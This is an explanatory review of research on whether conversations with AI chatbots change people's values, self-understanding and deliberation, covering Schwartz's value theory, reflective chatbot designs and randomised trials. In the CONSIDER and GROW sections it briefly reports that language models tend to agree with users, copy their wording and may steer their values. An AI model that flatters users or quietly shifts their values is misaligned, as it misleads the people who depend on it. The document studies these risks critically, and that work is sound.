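# How conversations with AI affect self-reflection and personal values

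## What can change in a conversation: preferences, values and self-understanding

People increasingly use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to talk through jobs, relationships and moral doubts. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction have begun to run experiments on whether these conversations change what people want, how they rank their aims, or how they describe their own character. Some researchers hope that chatbots can help people think about what matters to them, while others worry that chatbots do this thinking for them. Both groups talk about AI "changing people's values", a phrase that covers several kinds of change with little in common.

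Suppose a woman is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they are. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what to consider. The chatbot lists considerations on both sides, asks her a question or two and recommends nothing. By the end she is leaning towards the job, and she says her career matters more to her than she had realised. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) uses a similar case to introduce an experiment with 200 American adults, in which neutral conversations with three chatbots briefly shifted people's priorities towards their own interests. Whether the same has happened to this woman depends on what we mean by her values.

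She certainly has a new preference, meaning that she likes one option more than another in a particular choice. A value is a broader aim, such as security or achievement, that a person uses to judge many different situations. Lee and Law (2023), in *Value Reflection*, note that people judge interests and attitudes by how much they like a thing, and values by how important it is to them. The woman might like the new city less than the old one and still move there because achievement is important to her.

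Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, describe each person's values as a hierarchy of importance. This value hierarchy is lasting and usually changes over years. Value priorities are the relative weights a person gives to each value at the moment of judging. They can differ from the lasting order because what the person has just read or discussed brings some values to mind more than others. Self-concept is what people believe about their own traits and character, such as being ambitious or a loyal partner. Bardi and Goodwin treat values as central to the self, so they expect values to resist change more than attitudes do.

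### Five things that "changing her values" can mean

The smallest possible change is that she has stated a value more clearly. She used to say that work matters to her. Now she says that she wants to be good at something difficult and to have other people notice. If nothing else changed, she would have rated achievement as equally important before and after the conversation. Psychologists have an exercise for this, called values clarification, in which people identify their values and reflect on them. *The well-being and ill-being impacts of values clarification* (Napier and Mangat, 2026) reviews the randomised trials of this exercise.

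Or she may have discovered a value that she already held. In that case her rating does change, because she was describing herself wrongly before. Her past choices can show this. If she had been working late and cutting holidays short for years, those choices fit the new rating better than the old one. Her calendar or her sister would be a better source than her own memory because, as Bardi and Goodwin point out, people remember events that agree with their existing outlook and reinterpret those that don't. Lee and Law also describe an earlier study of value reflection in which participants had trouble connecting their values to their experiences.

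Another possible explanation is that the conversation made one value salient for an hour, as twenty minutes of talk about salary and promotion would for most people. In that case, her priorities shifted while her hierarchy of values stayed the same, so a second questionnaire a week later, with no reminder in between, should show the old ratings again. Such a shift can still have large consequences. If she accepts the offer within the hour, the contract will still be in force after the shift has passed.

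When people speak of a change of values, they usually mean a revision of the lasting hierarchy. In this case, the new rating holds for months. It also affects choices unrelated to this job, such as how she spends her weekends, and she can defend it when a friend argues the other side.

Displacement happens when a chatbot supplies a value that takes the place of a person's own. On a questionnaire it looks exactly like revision, since the rating rises and stays up. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the person would have come to hold a different value if the chatbot had leaned the other way. They can't learn this from one person, but they could give half of a group of people in the same position a chatbot that dwells on careers and the other half one that dwells on relationships, then check months later whether each half's values had shifted in the direction its chatbot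 leaned. It would also help to ask people for their reasons and check whether they have any that did not come from the chatbot. Even this would not fully settle the question, because people also take values from teachers and parents, and philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own.

One of these events can lead to another. Bardi and Goodwin suggest that a cue that at first affects a person without their noticing can prompt deliberate thought if it is strong or repeated, and so lead to a considered change. Their working definition of value change is a changed rating or ranking on a questionnaire, whether short-lived or lasting. Discovery, salience, revision and displacement all meet that definition, so an experiment that takes one measurement straight after a conversation cannot show which of them occurred.

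### Schwartz's circle and the portrait questionnaire

Much of this research is based on a theory of values that Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, first set out in 1992. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) explains values as goals that help people meet the universal requirements of human survival: satisfying their bodily needs, coordinating with one another and keeping their group going. Because every society faces these requirements, he expects people everywhere to recognise the same values, though they may rank them very differently.

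Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Two values are close together if one action can serve both, and far apart if serving one gets in the way of the other. Achievement and power are neighbours, since a promotion serves both. Benevolence, which in this theory means caring for the people one is close to, is across the circle from them. The circle is continuous, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful. The original theory has ten values and a refined version has nineteen, and both sets fit into the same four groups.

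| Group | Basic values | Pole | In the job case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Personal focus | The attraction of a new city and new work |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal focus | Higher pay and a more senior post |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Social focus | Keeping a settled life together |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Social focus | The partner's wish to stay |

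Openness to change is opposite conservation on the circle, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) says in *Understanding values* that people everywhere experience both conflicts. A second division combines these groups by whether their values concern one's own interests (personal focus) or one's relations with others (social focus). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement, and two values added in the refined version, humility and "face" (protecting one's public image), also fall between groups.

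A good deal of evidence supports the theory. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) tested the nineteen-value version on 6,059 people in ten countries and distinguished all nineteen values, in largely the predicted order. However, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes earlier attempts to validate the theory in China as inconsistent.

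In Schwartz's older survey, people rate the importance of abstract words such as "equality" or "wealth", which assumes that they have thought about their values in the abstract. The Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids this assumption by describing other people. Respondents say how similar each person is to them, usually on a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). For example, the portrait "It is important to her to have a good time" represents hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" represents conformity. The current version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 portraits, three for each of the nineteen values, and nine in ten people finish it within eight minutes.

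Researchers then subtract each person's average answer from their score on each value, because some people give high marks to everything. Someone who answers 5 throughout and someone who answers 3 throughout have both expressed no priorities. The adjusted score shows how much a value matters to a person relative to the others, so it can change even when the person's answers about that value do not. Suppose that after her conversation the woman marks achievement higher and leaves everything else the same. Her average rises, so her adjusted score for benevolence falls, although she cares about her partner as much as before. Some researchers criticise the adjustment for other reasons, and *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* repeats its tests on the raw scores as a check.

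Two other features of the questionnaire affect what it can show about chatbots. It names no situation because Schwartz wants it to capture values that hold across situations, but he accepts that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones. Answers to the same 57 portraits can therefore reflect a person's lasting hierarchy of values on a quiet morning and her momentary priorities straight after an argument about a job. Respondents also judge how similar they are to the person in each portrait, so a new self-concept could change the score too. If the chatbot had persuaded the woman that she is ambitious, she might rate herself as more like the people in the ambitious portraits without wanting anything new.

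The scores are also fairly noisy. Across many samples, Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.72 for the nineteen values, where 1 would mean that answers to the portraits for one value agree perfectly. For some values, reliability falls below 0.5. A small change in one person's score on one value is therefore very weak evidence that the value itself has changed, which is why the experiments compare averages across groups.

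### What psychologists knew before chatbots

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on psychological research by Baruch Fischhoff (1991) and by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (2006), according to which people in new situations construct a preference instead of recalling one, and reflection helps them turn their general values into a concrete choice. The woman has never had to weigh this salary against her partner's attachment to this city, so there may be no existing preference for the chatbot to distort. Because she will form her preference while deliberating, and a talk with a friend or a written list would have shaped it too, a changed preference is weak evidence of changed values.

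The evidence on values themselves comes from experiments, most of which share a design. Participants are randomly assigned to groups, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference suggests that the treatment caused it. What the comparison group does matters just as much. If its members do nothing, the difference might arise merely because the treated group thought about the topic. A static control group reads a fixed text or answers fixed questions instead of conversing. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, showed theirs a fixed page of AI-written considerations. The usual measure of a treatment's effect is the effect size d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores. Psychologists call a d of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At a d of 0.5, the average person in the treated group scores higher than roughly 69 per cent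 of the comparison group.

Thinking about why a value matters can be enough to change how important a person considers it. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that many values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few reasons ready for them. They asked students to write down why values such as helping others were or were not important to them, while a comparison group explained why they liked or disliked various drinks. The students who had examined their values then rated them differently. In a second experiment, this happened only when the researchers had not supplied supporting arguments beforehand, which fits the idea that the missing reasons were the cause. A chatbot that asks someone why loyalty matters to them is doing much the same thing, however neutral its wording, so a change in values after a reflective conversation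 does not by itself show that the AI steered the person toward it.

Two follow-ups suggest that thinking through reasons does more than bring a value to mind. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, found that people who had thought through the reasons for their views on equality later treated others more equally than people who had only been reminded of the value. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that participants who had worked out arguments about equality were less persuaded by a message against it than participants who had prepared nothing. One sign that a value has been revised rather than just made salient is that it holds up under attack, and experimenters can test this.

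Changing how much people care about one value can also change how much they care about others. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 175 students to five groups. A comparison group did a memory task. The other four saw a made-up ranking in which their peers put one set of values on top, and wrote about why their peers might think so. These students then gave more importance to the favoured set, including values in it that nobody had mentioned. They gave less importance to the set on the opposite side of the circle and did not change their ratings of the others. In another experiment, reminding people of achievement made them better at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter, while reminding them of benevolence had the opposite effects. If the same holds in the job case, a conversation that raises the woman's regard for achievement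 may lower the weight she gives her partner's wishes, even if it includes no criticism of the partner.

Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 14 articles with 25 experiments that tried to change values as Schwartz defines them. The effects were small to medium on average in the articles that gave effect sizes. Some treatments were slight. In one experiment, bicultural Chinese students looked at ten pictures. Western images raised their personal-focus values (d = 0.40) and Chinese images raised their social-focus values (d = 0.43), but the experiment had no untreated group. In another, teenagers who watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* came to care more about universalism (d = 0.40).

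These numbers probably overstate the treatments' effects. Most participants were undergraduates in a laboratory, several experiments took no measurement beforehand, and Russo and colleagues warn that failed attempts often go unpublished. They call the question of lasting change "unsolved", since only two of the studies followed people for any length of time after an intervention. In one of them, a Japanese study, people rated their values higher after imagining how it would feel to fulfil them. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues think Japanese politics at the time could have reinforced the last two.

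The other is the best evidence that a short session can have a lasting effect. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, designed a 30-minute programme to raise benevolence and tested it in three experiments with 142 students in all. Participants read evidence that caring for others does people good, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one such occasion, and wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. The comparison group did similar exercises about flexibility in personality. Russo and colleagues report that the treated students gave more weight to self-transcendence values immediately afterwards (d = 0.53), and that in a separate experiment the effect remained after four weeks (d = 0.43). The groups were small, with 36 students in the first of these experiments and 58 in the four-week one, so the exact figures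 are not very reliable. The programme was also one-sided. It chose the value, argued for it and had the students argue for it too, which is very different from asking people what they think is worth considering.

Bardi and Goodwin would expect the effect of most single events to fade, because people stop thinking about their values and the old ones return. They argue that change lasts when the same cue or challenge recurs and keeps pushing in the same direction, or occasionally when one long discussion connects the value with many parts of a person's life. They cite two studies that followed business students through their degree and found that self-enhancement rose and self-transcendence fell. An evening spent discussing a job offer with a chatbot looks like a single event, but taking every decision to the same chatbot for a year is closer to the business students' experience, provided its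 replies lean the same way each time.

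## How an AI can be built to ask questions instead of giving answers

If someone asks a typical chatbot about a job offer in another city, it will probably list options, weigh them up and suggest what to do. *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training, in which developers reward language models for being helpful and satisfying users. Several research teams have instead built chatbots that mostly ask questions, hoping that users will do more of the thinking themselves.

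A reflective dialogue is a conversation in which one party asks questions so that the other examines their own reasons, aims or assumptions. It differs from advice, which recommends an option, and from persuasion, where the speaker has settled on the answer beforehand. Persuasion can also take the form of a question, such as "Don't you owe it to yourself to try?" Therapy differs in that it aims to treat distress or a disorder. Therapists and reflective chatbots often ask the same questions, so the wording of a conversation does not always show whether it is therapy.

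Many of these chatbots rely on scaffolding, support that breaks a mental task into ordered steps while the person does the thinking. Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, built a simple chatbot of this kind for nine pupils at a robotics summer camp. A fixed script took each pupil through their goals, their plans and what had changed. After each open answer, a language model checked whether the pupil had said enough and, if not, wrote a follow-up question. For example, a pupil who planned to make a robot walk and talk "by coding" would be asked how. Some pupils gave fuller answers, but repetitive or ill-fitting questions put them off.

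The follow-up questions are often Socratic, named after Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs until they noticed the gaps. Designers typically instruct the language model to ask one short, neutral question at a time, refer to the user's own words and introduce no viewpoint of its own.

Some questions also take much more thought than others. In 2010 Rowanne Fleck and Geraldine Fitzpatrick, researchers in human–computer interaction, proposed five levels of reflection that designers still use. The descriptions below follow *Reflexa* (2026), and the questions are examples for the woman with the job offer.

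| Level | What the person does | A question for the job case |
|---|---|---|
| R0, description | Goes over events without explaining them | What does the offer include, and what has your partner said about it? |
| R1, explanation | Gives reasons | Why does the new post appeal to you? |
| R2, dialogue | Looks for connections and other perspectives | How would the first year there look to your partner? |
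| R3, transformation | Challenges their own assumptions | You say that refusing would end your career. What if it wouldn't? |
| R4, critique | Considers the wider social and ethical setting | Why do people expect ambitious workers to move, and who pays for it? |

The upper levels depend on the lower ones (*EmoTrack*, 2026), so a chatbot that opened with the R4 question would probably get a vague reply. More reflection is not always better, because it can turn into rumination, in which people go over the same worries without making progress (*Reflective Motion and a Physical Canvas*, 2026).

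### Liking a conversation and thinking harder

An easy way to build a reflective chatbot is to turn an exercise psychologists already use into a conversation. Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) did this in *GROW* with the Bull's-Eye Values Survey, which asks people what matters to them in four areas of life and how closely their recent actions match it. In the sample conversation, a student tells the GROW coach that success and good grades matter to her in her studies. The coach asks her to rate how closely her actions match this, from 1 to 7. She answers 3, and the coach moves on to relationships. It later uses her answers to help her set goals. The team presents GROW as coaching, not therapy. They kept students with more serious symptoms of depression out of the trial and put links to counselling services in the app.

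Thirty students used GROW, an AI coach, for a week, and 87 per cent called it somewhat or very helpful for their goals. One student complained that it always agreed and should have asked more questions. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers measured well-being but not whether the students' values had changed or become clearer.

An earlier experiment suggests that such ratings are a poor guide to how much people have reflected. Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023), in *Thinking Assistants*, recruited 80 adults online and asked them which would matter more over the next five years, professional success or work-life balance. They randomly assigned people to four groups of about 20. One group wrote their thoughts in an empty text box. The others talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, one that only gave advice, or one that did both. Two raters, who did not know which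 group each text came from, counted the reasons and decision strategies in it.

The average was 2.7. People whose chatbot combined questions with advice had significantly more than each of the other groups. Those who got only questions sometimes found them hard to answer or felt that they led nowhere, and eight of the 20 who got only advice complained of long, overloaded messages. However, the four groups did not differ significantly in their own ratings of how deeply they had thought and whether they had become more aware of their values.

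The experiment has weaknesses. With 20 people in each group, it could have missed a modest difference in the self-ratings. The group with the text box could stop after 30 words and five minutes, while the others had to exchange at least ten messages. The raters may also have counted strategies that participants merely adopted from the chatbot. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the advice-only chatbot made plenty of suggestions and its users still had fewer reasons.

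Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's assessments of themselves had an average correlation of 0.29 with outside standards, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In *Reflection Before Action*, 40 people wrote about a big decision, such as whether to have children, with almost no prompting. They judged their reflections to be deeper and broader than trained coders did.

One likely reason is that people cannot easily notice a thought they haven't had. If the woman never considers the move from her partner's side, she may still feel that she covered everything. A study that only asks people whether a chatbot helped them think can therefore report a benefit when they merely enjoyed the conversation. It can also miss a real benefit, as the self-ratings in *Thinking Assistants* may have done. The same doubt applies when people report that a conversation clarified their values.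 Outside raters provide a check on self-ratings, although they see only what people write down.

### Reflecti-Mate: finding the neglected thought

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), which follows the same team's *Reflection Before Action*, describes a chatbot that looks for thoughts missing from a user's reflection on a decision. The user first writes freely about the decision until they have nothing to add. A language model then splits the text into separate thoughts and sorts them. It labels thoughts about feelings and personal values as internal, those about facts, constraints and other people as external, and those that draw on the past as experiential. The rest are labelled "other".

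The program gives each thought a depth of 1, plus 1 for every reason or detail the user attached to it. For each kind of thought, it then calculates the breadth (the number of thoughts), total depth and average depth. Suppose the woman writes that she is excited about the work and gives two reasons. She also writes that she is afraid she would regret saying no, and that the salary is higher, with two details about what it would pay for.

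| Kind of thought | Breadth | Total depth | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (excitement, fear of regret) | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 |
| External (salary) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Experiential | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At every turn, the program chooses at random, with a set probability, whether to explore new thoughts or develop existing ones. To explore, it takes the kind of thought with the lowest total score and draws a question from a list that the researchers wrote. Here it might ask what lessons from her past could help her decide. To develop an existing thought, it looks for one that the user has barely discussed, in this case the fear of regret, and the language model writes a Socratic question about it. If the user has little to say about a thought, the program becomes less likely to return to it. It updates the scores after each answer. When users ask for advice, the chatbot tells them it cannot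 give any.

The researchers tested Reflecti-Mate on 128 people who were facing a big life decision. Half, chosen at random, used Reflecti-Mate, and the rest used a baseline chatbot with the same language model and the same goal of broadening and deepening reflection, but without the scores. A word-counting program found that the Reflecti-Mate group used proportionally fewer words expressing reasoning than the baseline group (d = −0.51) and more expressing emotion (d = 0.35) and intuition (d = 0.24). In the Reflecti-Mate group, 72 per cent agreed that the questions had helped them to combine "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 per cent in the baseline group. The two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions had helped them to elaborate.

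These results show a change in how people wrote and in how they rated the chatbot. Part of the change follows from the design. Someone asked about their emotions will use emotion words in the answer, and a question about past experience is bound to produce past-tense verbs, which the program counted as a sign of intuition. There is only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that Reflecti-Mate preserves each person's own style of thinking. Among people who had begun with the most emotional language, emotional words fell by the same amount with both chatbots (d = −1.14). The researchers did not measure participants' values or follow up on their decisions. In a later study by the same team, the chatbot shows users the pattern it finds in their thoughts.

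### CONSIDER: disagreeing with the user on purpose

Reflecti-Mate introduces no opinions, so it will not give people a good argument against their view if they have never heard one. This is a serious gap on moral questions. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, agree with other ethicists that an AI should develop people's moral reasoning through Socratic questions and not act as an authority. But they think Socratic questions are not enough for disputes such as abortion or immigration, where each side has a coherent set of values and many people avoid the subject. They base this on John Stuart Mill's argument that an opposing view may be true or partly true, or may at least make people understand why they hold their own.

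The CONSIDER prototype divides the work among several AI agents. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified. An agent then asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct. Another agent uses this summary to create an opponent with core values, commitments it will not give up, claims it would make, and a main reason for rejecting the user's position. The designers fix this profile before the argument starts because language models tend to agree with users and copy their wording, which would gradually soften the opponent's position.

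The user then argues with an agent that speaks from the opposing profile. The agent gives reasons, asks for clarification, and tries to separate disputes about facts from conflicts about which value should come first. Afterwards, other agents analyse the transcript and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they differed, and where they might have agreed on points that never came up. They also assess how far the user admitted uncertainty and which moral concerns, such as harm or fairness, featured most.

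CONSIDER is meant to leave users with a clearer idea of their own values, whether or not they change their minds. This goal distinguishes it from an AI built to persuade, though the two look much alike when they argue for a view. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise studies that count a move towards the middle of an opinion scale as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to an AI that sounds confident.

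No user study has yet tested whether CONSIDER achieves its goal. Sixteen experts who tried it at a seminar in February 2026 warned that users might try to win the argument, or become more fixed in their opinions because the challenge feels like an attack on who they are. Another risk is that, over repeated use, users may adopt the AI's summary of their beliefs in place of their own words. Letting users correct and confirm the summary is only a partial safeguard, since people can readily accept a fluent description that is slightly wrong.

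### Turning a dialogue into instructions for an AI

The designs described so far are meant to help only the user learn. Blair and colleagues built a system in which the AI also learns what the user means by a value, so that it can act accordingly. They call the result a reward model, a program that scores an AI's behaviour during training. The system builds a separate reward model for each person, whereas developers usually build one from the judgments of many people, which can drown out minority views.

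*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) illustrates the question-asking approach with a small computer game in which four characters each own an orchard. The user says that the main character should behave respectfully. The system shows a few very different examples of the character's behaviour, and the user says whether each one is respectful and why. A language model then guesses what the user is basing these judgments on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests other things to consider, such as whether it picks up garbage or steals apples. The user accepts or rejects these ideas and can go back and judge the examples again.

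Next, the system asks the user about the example that is hardest to classify, which is the one where the language model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest. The finished reward model is a language model that uses the whole conversation, including the user's explanations, to judge new behaviour.

Twenty-one people from a Canadian university used the system to define respect, and nine others used it for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. After the conversation, each person judged 50 new cases. The researchers compared the full system with a version that left out the reflective exchange. For respect, the full system matched people's judgments 68 per cent of the time and the reduced version 59 per cent, on a measure where guessing would score 50. For the car dilemmas, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent, though a result from nine people is shaky.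 A simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgments scored 79 per cent on the car dilemmas.

The comparison shows that the reflective exchange gave the AI useful information, but not that reflection brought people closer to what they had valued all along. People judged the test cases after the conversation, so if it had changed their idea of respect, the full system would have had the new idea to work from and the reduced version only the old one. The interviews suggest that some people's ideas did change. Several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definition of respect or think of it in new ways, while at least one kept the original definition. A third of the participants in the respect study went back to judge the first examples again.

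### A question also chooses the subject

The questions a chatbot asks influence what its users think about, even if it recommends nothing. The baseline chatbot in the Reflecti-Mate study was instructed to stay neutral, introduce no viewpoints, and help people draw on feelings and intuition as well as reasoning. But whether its users started out reserved, emotional or intuitive, they moved towards the language of reasoning (d = 0.27 to 0.74), which the designers had not intended.

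What people think about can shift in the same way. In *Thinking Assistants*, people whose chatbot combined questions with advice used more words about leisure than any other group. In a sample reply, that chatbot asked whether the user took more joy in professional milestones or put personal time, health and relationships first. The question is fair, but it may have prompted people to write about leisure by listing three alternatives to professional success.

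A chatbot might ask the woman with the job offer "What would you regret never having tried?" or "Whose life would change most if you moved?" Both questions are short and neutral and recommend nothing, but the first directs her attention to her own wish for something new, and the second to the people close to her. Maio and Olson found that people who write down their reasons for a value sometimes rate it differently afterwards, so the choice of question could affect her value priorities as well as her mood. None of the studies of these chatbots measured values before and after, so they cannot show whether it does.

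Tighter rules for the questions would not remove the problem. If the chatbot asks only about what she has already said, it leaves out whatever she has overlooked, but to ask about anything more, somebody has to decide in advance what a person ought to consider. Reflecti-Mate's eight questions for exploring new ground cover gut feelings, emotions, what the heart wants, past experience, other people's stories, and the external factors and constraints that bear on the decision. None is about how the decision would affect anyone else, so her partner's wish to stay would most naturally come up as a constraint.

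## What randomised trials of AI-guided reflection found

Several larger randomised experiments have tested whether a reflective conversation with an AI changes people. Only some had a comparison group that reflected on the same subject in writing. Without such a group, an experiment can show that reflecting with the AI had an effect, but not whether answering a few good questions on paper would have had the same effect.

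### A twelve-minute lesson in humility

Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. Psychologists usually treat it as a stable trait, and in earlier studies neither a five-week philosophy course nor a week-long philosophy camp reliably raised it. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot could raise it.

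The researchers recruited 400 American adults online and gave half of them a 12-minute conversation about intellectual humility with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The conversation had three four-minute stages, following a scheme that teachers use to order tasks from easy to demanding. Participants first explained the idea in their own words, then applied it to situations the chatbot described, and finally came up with their own examples and justified them. The chatbot kept its replies to 20 to 40 words and asked one Socratic question each time. The other 200 people spent the same time talking to the model about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

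Everyone rated six statements about themselves from 1 to 7 before the conversation, straight afterwards and two weeks later. The average rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the comparison group, so the lesson added about 0.19 points. Mahjabin and Baten report this as an effect size of g = 0.46, which they call moderate (g is a version of d corrected for small samples). That figure is consistent with dividing the 0.19 points by the spread of people's changes, about 0.4 points. Dividing instead by the spread of their scores before the conversation, 0.76 points, would give an effect size of about 0.25, which psychologists would call small.

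The average also hides large differences between people. Mahjabin and Baten calculated that a person's score had to move by 0.78 points before measurement error became an unlikely explanation. By this standard, 14.5 per cent of the humility group (29 people) improved, compared with 4.5 per cent of the comparison group (9 people). The questionnaire could not reliably detect any change in most people. Neither political affiliation nor personality detectably affected who benefited.

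Two weeks later, 346 of the 400 answered again, and the gap between the groups was still 0.19 points. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that up to half of the effect had faded. Even so, few earlier experiments on values followed people for that long.

However, the participants may only have learned what to say. The researchers instructed the chatbot to teach three habits: noticing how much one doesn't know, taking opposing views seriously, and changing one's mind when the evidence is strong. Participants then answered questions about whether they accept that their beliefs may be wrong, value differing opinions, and reconsider their own opinions when they see new evidence. After 12 minutes on the benefits of these habits, they could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. Psychologists call the influence of such guesses a demand effect, and it can happen without lying.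 Someone who has just thought of a time when admitting a mistake helped may sincerely rate themselves as humbler, without being any quicker to admit the next one.

Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire by citing earlier research, which found that the wish to look good has little influence on the answers, and that people with high scores seek out more information and acknowledge their limits more readily. They also argue that behaviour would be hard to interpret, since a person who stays polite in an argument might be humble or might just dislike conflict. These are good reasons to trust the questionnaire when people haven't just had a lesson on its contents. After such a lesson, scores may no longer match behaviour, and the trial did not test whether they did. The follow-up is weak evidence that people weren't just trying to please, because a passing wish to do so would probably have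 worn off in two weeks. But people can also remember a lesson for two weeks, and they were rating the same six statements for the third time.

The trial had no comparison group that read a page about intellectual humility and answered fixed questions on it, so we can't tell whether the conversation with the AI worked better than a worksheet would have.

### Seven minutes with an AI reflector

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and MIT went further by looking at how people argued in a discussion with strangers, as well as how they described themselves, and by including a group that reflected in writing.

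The 1,173 American participants each read a short neutral text about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting the police use live facial recognition in public, or requiring people to work, study or do community service to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot called the AI Reflector. Others wrote down what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in 391 groups of three, each made up of people who had done the same activity.

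The chatbot had the same aims as the written questions. Its instructions were not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's position, or try to make the user less extreme, but it could raise a consideration from the other side. One participant opposed facial recognition because people cannot consent to it. The chatbot pointed out that a supporter might see it as a necessary trade-off for public safety, and asked how that supporter would think about the privacy concern. The participant's rating stayed at 1 throughout, but during the discussion they acknowledged that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people.

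Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which gives a message points for qualities such as reasoning, respect for opposing arguments and attempts to find common ground. Groups that had talked to the AI scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or reflected in writing (d = 0.27). The writing and video groups did not differ detectably (d = 0.05). About 62 per cent of the AI groups scored higher than the median video group.

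The advantage over writing is the less certain of these results. When the researchers weighted each group member equally, instead of each message, the advantage shrank to d = 0.23 and narrowly missed statistical significance. People in the AI condition were also more likely to look things up, because the chatbot suggested a search when they asked it for facts. Some may have argued better because they were better informed.

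Disagreement within the group also seemed to matter. In the 303 groups whose members started out on opposite sides, the AI's advantage was d = 0.38 over the video and 0.30 over writing. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three conditions scored about the same. This may be because reflection mainly prepares people for objections, and groups that agree raise few of them. But 88 groups are too few to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the divided groups.

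The language model that had acted as the reflector, Google's Gemma 4, also scored the messages, so it might have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing. The researchers had a second Google model score all the messages, and the two models' scores for the groups correlated at 0.88. They also asked people to score 108 messages, with three raters for each. The human totals correlated fairly strongly with Gemma's (0.70), but the scores for respect towards the groups affected by a policy showed almost no correlation (0.05). The overall scores are therefore more trustworthy than the separate ones for respect.

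### When people changed their minds

Participants rated their agreement with the policy before and after the seven-minute period, and again after the group discussion. These ratings are more direct evidence of revised views than the quality of the discussion is, because they show who reconsidered and when.

| | AI Reflector | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
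| Moved between for, neutral and against in that time | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average distance from first rating after the seven minutes | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average distance from first rating after the discussion | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

More than one in six people who watched an unrelated video changed their rating of the policy. They may have kept thinking about the policy, or they may never have had an exact number in mind. Compared with the video group, the share who changed their rating was about 13 percentage points higher with the AI and about 6 points higher with writing, so nearly half of the AI's effect on this measure could come from reflection that doesn't require a chatbot. The AI roughly doubled the share who changed sides, while writing had little effect on it.

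By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had changed their views by about the same amount. Those who had watched the video caught up by changing their views more while talking to their group (0.70 points, compared with 0.55 in the AI condition). Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot led people to go through part of the discussion in their heads beforehand, which the political philosopher Robert Goodin calls "deliberation within". They do not assume that changing one's mind is good, and they accept that a change during the chat could reflect careful thought or steering by the AI. But they conclude that the AI did not systematically steer people, because neither the total amount of change nor its direction differed between the conditions.

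This is fairly good evidence against a consistent push on these three policies. It does not show that people ended up with the opinions they would have had without the AI, since the total change could be the same even if different people changed. Some of the early changes also did not last. The average shifts in the AI condition, 0.42 points during reflection and 0.55 during the discussion, add up to 0.97, but the final average shift was 0.73, so some people must have moved one way and then back. The same happened to a lesser extent in the video condition (0.94 against 0.79).

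Participants also gave their final ratings after talking with two other people, who could challenge anything the AI had made seem too important. The woman with the job offer might accept it by email straight after using the chatbot, so the ratings from before the discussion are a better guide for someone in her position. The AI had a larger effect on those earlier ratings. Li and colleagues did not contact participants again after the session, so nobody knows how long any of the changes lasted.

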